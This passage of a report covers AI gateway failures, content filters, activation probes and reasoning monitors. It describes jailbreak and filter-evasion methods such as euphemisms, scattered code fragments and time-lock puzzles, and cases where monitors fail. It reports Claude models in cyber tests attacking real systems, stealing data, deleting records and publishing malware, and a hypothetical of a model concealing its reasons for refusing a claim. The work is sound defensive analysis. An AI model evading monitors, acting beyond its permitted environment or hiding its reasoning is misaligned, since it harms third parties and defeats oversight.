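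Some customers make an attack much easier. *Breaking LiteLLM* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key at all, so anyone who found one could have used it without a stolen credential.

### Failures without an attacker

A gateway has to keep up with every provider's models, prices and message formats, and LiteLLM's incident reports describe many ways this went wrong in 2026.

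| Date | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | A faulty entry in the price list made gateways use an old copy | Requests continued, but some gateways stopped tracking the cost of newer models |
| 23 February | Access rules relied on an outdated list of models | Gateways blocked newly added models for about three hours |
| 24 February | Gateways sent encrypted reasoning to a different account from the one that had produced it | Follow-up requests failed |
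| 18 March | Logs of content checks included request headers | Credentials appeared in the logs in plain text |
| 4–10 July | Gateways moved some instructions to a different part of the message | Daily spending doubled or tripled for teams that reported the problem |
| 7–9 September | Records of failed attempts grew with every retry | One customer's gateways ran out of memory and crashed |

The February fault affected companies that allow all of a provider's models with a single rule, such as "anthropic/*" for Anthropic. When LiteLLM added Claude Sonnet 4.6 to its price list, it did not update a second list that the access rules used, so gateways refused requests for the new model. The same fault could affect rules for other providers.

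The gateway failed closed, which was inconvenient but safe. In January it had failed open, letting through requests to models with unknown prices. A cautious company might worry more that the "anthropic/*" rule, when it works, approves each new Anthropic model before the company has tested it.

The March fault came from guardrails, a safety feature that lets LiteLLM customers add their own checks on requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request along with its result, LiteLLM could log all of it, including the credential in its header. Administrators who could view spending records, and anyone with access to the customer's monitoring system, could then read the credential. LiteLLM lists the duration of the problem as unknown.

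Someone who copied a caller's credential from those logs could send requests as that caller, and the gateway would record the caller as the confirmed sender. Each provider or monitoring tool that a gateway connects to is another place where a credential can end up. A gateway therefore has to remove credentials before it passes a request to any other component, including a safety check.

The problem began in July with a poorly documented change in how new Claude models and Anthropic's coding tool used instructions. LiteLLM's translation of those messages stopped the provider from reusing its work on earlier parts of a conversation, and the share of reused work fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Answers were still correct and no requests failed, so customers could notice the fault only from their usage figures or bills. A translation error that weakened a safety instruction might not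 show up in the bill either.

The September crash also started with a protective measure. LiteLLM had begun passing its records of failed attempts through a function that hides credentials. Because of a flaw in how this function copied the records, they roughly doubled in size with each retry:

size after n retries ≈ 2ⁿ × original size.

After 20 retries, a record would be about a million times its original size. One customer's provider kept failing while a supporting database was unreachable, and a single process grew to 61 gigabytes. LiteLLM had already written a fix but left it out of the version the customer was running.

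### Why a gateway can read and alter traffic

When an application connects directly to a provider, encryption stops anyone between them from reading or changing the messages. A gateway replaces this connection with two, one to the application and one to the provider. It decrypts each message it receives and encrypts it again before passing it on, so the full text exists unencrypted inside the gateway.

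A gateway such as Cosmos needs that text to find the model name, translate formats and scan for card numbers. But whoever controls the gateway can also copy or change the text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the application can't tell whether it received the provider's exact answer or a substitute. This is especially dangerous for AI agents. If the model returns an instruction to open a claim and the gateway changes "open" to "delete", the agent will delete the claim.

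Some operators abuse this position. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues of 428 third-party routers, which forward requests to providers much as gateways do. Nine altered tool calls, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them.

### Relaying messages without reading them

Xie and colleagues propose a gateway called AEGIS whose operator cannot read or change the messages. The hardware certifies the gateway's software through attestation, which some providers use for models. Only a small relay program handles unencrypted messages, and it runs in a protected area of the machine called an enclave. The rest of the gateway runs outside the enclave.

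Before using AEGIS, a customer reads the relay's public source code, builds the program from it and stores the resulting hash. A request then takes these steps:

1. A small program on the customer's machine asks the enclave for a signed report of the software it is running. If the hash in the report doesn't match, the program sends nothing.
2. If it matches, the program sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
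3. The relay passes the caller's credential and a few labels, such as the model name, to the software outside. That software checks the caller, chooses a provider account and supplies the provider credential.
4. The relay sends the text of the request to the provider unchanged. It can use only addresses fixed in its own code, so the operator can't redirect the message.
5. The relay returns the answer unchanged and reports the token counts, status and delay to the software outside.

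The part of the relay that handles unencrypted text has 851 lines of code, compared with about 52,000 in PayPal's gateway and its supporting services. This comes much closer to meeting Anderson's condition that people can analyse the whole monitor. In a small test, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the relay's code and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other found eight. The relay adds about 6 milliseconds to each request, which would hardly matter when a model takes seconds to answer.

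Like LiteLLM's signatures, attestation can't show that a program is harmless, so AEGIS keeps the relay small enough for customers to check and records each version in a public log. If an operator replaced the relay with a malicious version, its hash would change and customers' programs would not connect. But customers who approved the new version without reading it would lose this protection, much as LiteLLM's customers did when they installed version 1.107.0.

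AEGIS would have prevented only part of the damage from malware like October's. It stores provider credentials outside the enclave, so malware on the machine could still steal them, although it couldn't read the prompts passing through the relay. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages.

Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest and that the enclave's hardware is sound. If a provider secretly runs a cheaper model, AEGIS delivers that model's answer unaltered. If a model sends an agent a request to delete a claim, AEGIS delivers that too.

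### A layer that cannot read cannot filter

AEGIS suits someone who has to send requests through a stranger's router. But an insurer that runs its own gateway is the operator that AEGIS keeps out of the messages. The insurer could still check callers, enforce token budgets and choose provider accounts, but it could not scan prompts for medical data, block instructions for fraud or inspect an agent's tool calls. It also could not translate between providers' formats, since the relay doesn't change messages.

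The insurer could put a content filter inside the enclave, but the filter might be a large language model that the insurer updates often, and customers could then no longer check all the protected code by reading it. If the filter could also rewrite messages, attestation would no longer show that the provider's exact answer had reached the application. For similar reasons, Xie and colleagues rejected putting a whole gateway in the enclave.

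The insurer could also check content before encrypting it. Its own gateway would read and filter each request, then use a sealed relay for any that had to pass through another company's router, so that company couldn't read or change them. But the insurer's gateway would still have access to everything, so a malicious update to it could expose every prompt and credential it handled.

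## Harms that prompts, outputs and metadata do not show

An insurer that runs its own gateway can add a content filter, a program that reads each prompt or answer and labels it harmful or harmless. Many such filters are language models, either small ones trained for the job or general ones instructed to judge the text. They need only the text, so one filter works with every provider's models. A provider can also monitor the reasoning its model writes before answering and the calculations inside the model, neither of which has to leave its servers. Experiments comparing these monitors give an idea of how much a gateway loses by not seeing the reasoning or calculations.

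### How much harmful text a filter catches

Early independent tests of filters were discouraging. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five that any organisation could install. NVIDIA's NeMo flagged 93% of undisguised requests for help with malware, Lakera Guard 90% and LLM Guard none. NeMo also wrongly flagged 19% of harmless prompts, and Lakera 10%. Asking GPT-4 whether each prompt was harmful worked better overall than any of the five filters, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts.

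A year later, specialised filters had caught up with general models on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters and the best general models both detected 93% to 96% of harmful text, with similarly low false-alarm rates, and the specialised filters were typically about five times as fast. General models were better at spotting jailbreaks on three of four datasets, but closed ones cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised filters. The tests of plain requests and answers left out borderline cases, so the 93% to 96% applies to clearly harmful text, which is the easiest kind to judge.

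Detection can fall sharply when the wording is new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 82% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. It correctly judged 91% of the prompts from public collections, but only 34% of the 145 new prompts that Young added. The developers may have trained the filter on the public prompts, although Young could not prove this. The new set was also small, and its prompts used disguises that seemed likely to get past filters.

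Many of the new prompts sounded like ordinary business requests. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. Young counts this as an attack, but a real vendor could send the same words, so no filter that reads only the prompt could label both correctly.

Young also found that two of the filters sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it, in 13.6% of responses from one and 11.1% from the other. A gateway should therefore accept only a valid label from its filter, block the request if the filter returns anything else, and never show the filter's text to the caller.

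A filter's detection rate depends so much on the test that a single figure means little. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety rules for AI agents, tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on harmful text and on malicious instructions planted in material an agent reads. The table compares these results with Young's for the same 8-billion-parameter filter.

| Test of Llama Guard 3 | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
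|---|---|---|
| Young's mix of public and new prompts | 22% | 3% |
| Selected rule violations in *What Can Be Enforced?* | 85% | 9% |
| Planted instructions in *What Can Be Enforced?* | 54% | 10% |

Meta trained the filter to recognise harmful content, and an instruction such as "approve this payment" contains none. An insurer worried about agents would learn little from the filter's score on violent or hateful text, and would have to test the filter on the kinds of tool calls its own agents make.

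False alarms also matter more at a gateway than in a laboratory. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters and found PolyGuard-8B to be one of the few that balanced missed threats and false alarms well on prompts. It missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. If that false-alarm rate held for an insurer's 50,000 requests a day, the filter would stop about 4,500 legitimate requests. Ordinary office work is probably easier to recognise as safe than the test prompts, but the insurer would have to measure this before letting the filter block anything.

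A filter that rarely raises false alarms may miss more harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. Four specialised filters raised fewer false alarms, but they could miss more harmful content in areas their documentation didn't cover. One general model with few false alarms passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, perhaps because it contained no slur.

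### What providers gain by looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns them into a score for harmfulness:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are activations and training on harmful and harmless examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

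Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared four systems meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They invited people to look for jailbreaks that would make Claude answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a single jailbreak as a serious weakness if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

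| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text filters for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One text filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap text filter, then a stronger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a text filter together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

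The probe's clearest benefit is its cost, which was an eighth of the best text-only system's. The evidence that it also made the system safer is weaker, because the rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discovered weaknesses, and chance could explain much of the difference between them. The system with the probe also refused slightly more real requests than the two before it.

A separate test on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts gives better evidence that adding probes improves on text filters alone. The probe alone did almost as well as the stronger text filter, and the two together did better than either because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

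A gateway can't read Claude's activations, but it can check the prompt and reply together, which is the improvement in the table's second row. People had evaded the older system by getting Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the prompt. By default, PayPal's gateway doesn't inspect the text of replies, so it can't make this combined check.

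Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One used a probe inside Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other gave the same model the text and asked it whether the request was an attack.

| Test set | Gemini reading the text | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | |
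| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 14% | 7% |
| **Attacks detected** | | |
| Short, direct requests | 91% | 91% |
| Requests buried in very long prompts | 94% | 97% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 86% | 74% |
| Known jailbreaks | 91% | 98% |
| Newly written disguises | 79% | 58% |

The text judge was slightly more accurate overall on the researchers' measure, which penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for most requests and Gemini only for the uncertain ones gave a lower error rate than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

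Later studies also found that access to activations is useful but does not guarantee better detection. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), every monitor was nearly perfect on the kind of prompts it had trained on. At a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%, however, the activation monitor Latent Guard caught only 23% of reworded harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, caught about 40%.

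*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports better results for a newer probe, which detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, at a setting chosen to flag no more than 5% of harmless records. The probe scores each passage as the model produces it, so a provider can intervene partway through an answer. A gateway can also stop an answer partway, but only after receiving the harmful words, and it would have to hold back each piece of the reply until its filter had checked it.

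Most of what activations reveal can also be recovered later. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, gave four open models moral questions with a hint about the answer. They trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the model's choice. Some monitors used activations from the original exchange, while others used activations that the same model produced when reading a transcript of it in a different format.

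Each monitor's score is how often it ranked a random case where the hint had changed the answer above a random case where it hadn't. The monitors with the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98, and most of the others scored 0.95 to 0.97. The original activations helped more in cases where rephrasing the question changed whether the hint affected the answer.

An insurer could store conversations with an open-weight model and later run them through its own copy with little loss of information. It can't do this for Claude or Gemini because it doesn't have their weights.

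### Reasoning that the gateway cannot read

Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) ranks what a monitor may have access to by how close it is to the model's calculations, from activations to the raw trace to a version that the provider has summarised or filtered. The paper warns that researchers often treat results from one level as if they applied to another. For example, a test showing that raw traces reveal misbehaviour doesn't show that a gateway could find it in a provider's summary.

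Providers often withhold the reasoning trace, partly to make their models harder to copy. A gateway may receive none of it, a summary, or an encrypted version. Without the trace, the gateway's filter can check only the answer and any tool calls. A summary gives the filter more to check, but the provider's software selects what to leave out. The filter can't read encrypted reasoning, but the gateway must still handle it correctly because applications send it back with the next message so the model can continue from it.

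On 24 February, a fault in LiteLLM sent follow-up messages to the wrong account. The provider rejected the encrypted reasoning in them because it was tied to the organisation whose key had produced it. The gateway could store the reasoning and send it to the right account, but could not check its contents.

How much this matters depends on what the answer leaves out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors on small research models that run text through the same layers several times. The prompts contained a cue, such as a suggested answer, and the monitors checked for signs that it had influenced the model. A monitor given only the final response did much worse than one given the reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning linked the answer to the cue but the final response did not, even though the prompt had asked for a brief explanation.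 The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment. The gap between the monitors may be larger or smaller in commercial models.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their final explanations in ordinary problem-solving. Evaluation steps, such as checking an assumption, made up 18.8% of the reasoning but only 5.4% of the final explanation. The researchers expected this because an explanation is supposed to be shorter than the work behind it, but a safety monitor often needs to read those evaluation steps.

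Suppose a model drafts a letter refusing an insurance claim. In its reasoning trace, it writes that the policy probably covers the damage, but chooses to refuse because its instructions stress saving money. The letter cites a policy clause and mentions neither point. A monitor with access to the trace could send the claim to a person for review, but a gateway with access only to the letter would see a polite refusal with a plausible reason.

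An insurer that needs the trace for such decisions can run an open-weight model itself, so that no provider can withhold the trace. It would then have to accept any weaker performance compared with closed models.

### What mathematics says about weak filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models are beyond the help of any filter much weaker than the model. The proof hides harmful instructions in a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. In a well-known design, the key to the message is

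x^(2^t) mod N,

the remainder after dividing a huge power of x by N, where N is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else has to square a number t times, one step after another, and adding more computers doesn't help.

A model may have time to do all t steps and follow whatever instructions it finds, while a much faster filter has to classify the prompt before it could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues show how to write the puzzle into a prompt so that it looks like an ordinary one. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model of this kind and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

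In the earlier cases, missing information limited the detection rate a layer could reach. Here the prompt may contain everything needed to recognise the harm, but the filter doesn't have enough time to analyse it.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts vary widely, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and lacks full access to the model's internals. It proves only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that today's commercial models would solve such puzzles and act on the result, and it gives no detection rate for ordinary misuse. It also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would use the untrusted model, but an insurer might pay for a second opinion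 on its riskiest requests.

A second theorem is about filtering answers. For every model, there is another of similar speed that gives harmful answers, and no efficient filter can tell those answers from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result depends on a definition of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. It applies where judging the consequences of an answer is too hard, so it does not rule out a filter that looks for bomb recipes.

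Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe. They point out that attacks once dismissed as theoretical have later succeeded, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder, practical attack similar to the puzzle. People hid a forbidden request in scattered pieces of computer code, which the model put together but the prompt filter did not.

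These tricks can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this type and to 49% under another. The hidden request also tends to become visible once the model starts answering, which is another reason for a gateway to check answers. The theorem is a good reason to doubt any promise that a low-compute filter will stop every attack, but measured detection rates are a better guide to how a filter will perform in practice.

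### Ordinary requests with a harmful purpose

Suppose someone at the insurer asks a model to list elderly customers who recently received large payments. A fraud investigator might need this list to warn the customers about scams, and a dishonest employee might sell it to scammers. The model, the prompt and the answer are the same in both cases.

Inspecting the model's activations wouldn't show which of the two is asking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested whether probes could separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. It considered only what a request asks for, not hidden intentions or whether the person really has permission. The activations can't contain the insurer's list of fraud investigators unless someone puts it in the prompt. The insurer can check the caller's role in its staff records, but a real investigator could still sell the list.

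A harmful task can also be split across several models so that each request looks harmless. A gateway is better placed than any single provider to detect this, because it may hold all the requests while each provider has only those sent to its own models. To do so, the gateway must link each request to a person, keep the text long enough to compare requests from different days, and have a filter that analyzes them together. PayPal's usage records contain users' names but not the text of their requests.

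The gateway has this advantage only for its own callers. If an employee sends one piece from a personal account, or works with someone at another company, the gateway receives only some of the pieces. A provider can compare its customers and investigate those who act together. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. An insurer's gateway would have had no record of most of them. But if a provider reports an employee's code, the insurer can add requests from its own records that the provider never received.

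### When the prompt is wrong about the world

Sometimes a whole conversation rests on a false statement that neither the model nor the gateway made. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company. Each prompt described a fictional target, asked the model to retrieve a secret from it, and stated that the model had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

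Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

These runs were harmful because the connection was open. A gateway between the exercise and the model would have received a request for a simulated attack, followed by commands for carrying it out. A properly isolated exercise produces much the same text, at least at first. According to Anthropic, cyber filters it developed for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But testers normally switch such filters off for these exercises, because the exercises consist of attacks.

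The text did contain clues. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A less thorough search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The clues were enough to find the incidents afterwards, but a gateway would have had to recognise them during the run, when the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access.

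Reading the model's reasoning did not always help. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the reasoning in finished transcripts for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents but not the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased, because the model kept discounting evidence that the internet was real. In reruns with clearer evidence, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Tests of the model's activations gave only weak evidence that its written reasoning differed from its internal state.

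Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the exercise would have been much simpler than any of these monitors and would have worked better. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended.

An insurer could make the same mistake with its claims system. Suppose a developer tells an agent that it is working on a test copy of the database, but gives it the password for the live one. The agent deletes 500 records to prepare for a test. The gateway's log shows an approved model deleting test data on a developer's instructions, so the insurer has to look at the database to discover the error. It can prevent the error by giving the agent a password that opens only the test copy, which works regardless of the prompt.

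### Who holds the missing evidence

Some harms occur only after the answer has passed through the gateway. An employee might ask for a polite letter inviting customers to confirm their bank details. The insurer could send it for good reasons, or the employee could send it from a false address to steal money. The difference appears only in the mail system, in customers' complaints or in a police investigation. Ball and colleagues observe that, in some situations, nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out.

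Other harms are not visible in any single answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to save money. Similar harm can be spread across thousands of separate decisions. Suppose a model recommends refusing 12% of claims from customers under 60 and 18% of claims from older customers, with a plausible reason each time. In a sample of 100 claims from each group, chance commonly moves the gap by about 5 percentage points, so a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 claims from each group, chance usually moves it by only about 1 point, so the same gap gives the insurer good reason to investigate.

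The gateway could collect all 4,000 recommendations, but its records may not include the customers' ages, which are in the claims database. They also won't show which recommendations the claims handlers followed. Even with that information, the insurer would have to check whether the two groups had made different kinds of claims before concluding that the model was biased.

| Harm | Evidence that would reveal it | Who holds the evidence |
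|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | The prompt and answer, read together | The gateway, if it reads answers, and the provider |
| Leaked data | The words sent, and a record of which data are confidential and who may receive them | The gateway has the words; the data's owner has the record |
| Bad intent behind ordinary requests | The person's role, permissions and conduct elsewhere | The employer, and sometimes the police |
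| Harm spread over accounts | Requests linked by person, payment, network address or timing | Each provider for its own accounts, and the gateway for its own callers |
| Hidden reasoning | The raw trace, and activations for anything the model didn't write down | The provider, or an organisation that runs the model itself |
| Effects of tool actions | Records of what changed in the system the tool reached, and of network connections | Whoever operates that system and network |
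| Later use of outputs | What people did with the text, and what happened to those who received it | Recipients, mail systems and investigators |
| Bias visible only across many decisions | Decisions and outcomes for each group over months, with the relevant differences between cases | The organisation making the decisions, and any auditor to whom it gives the data |
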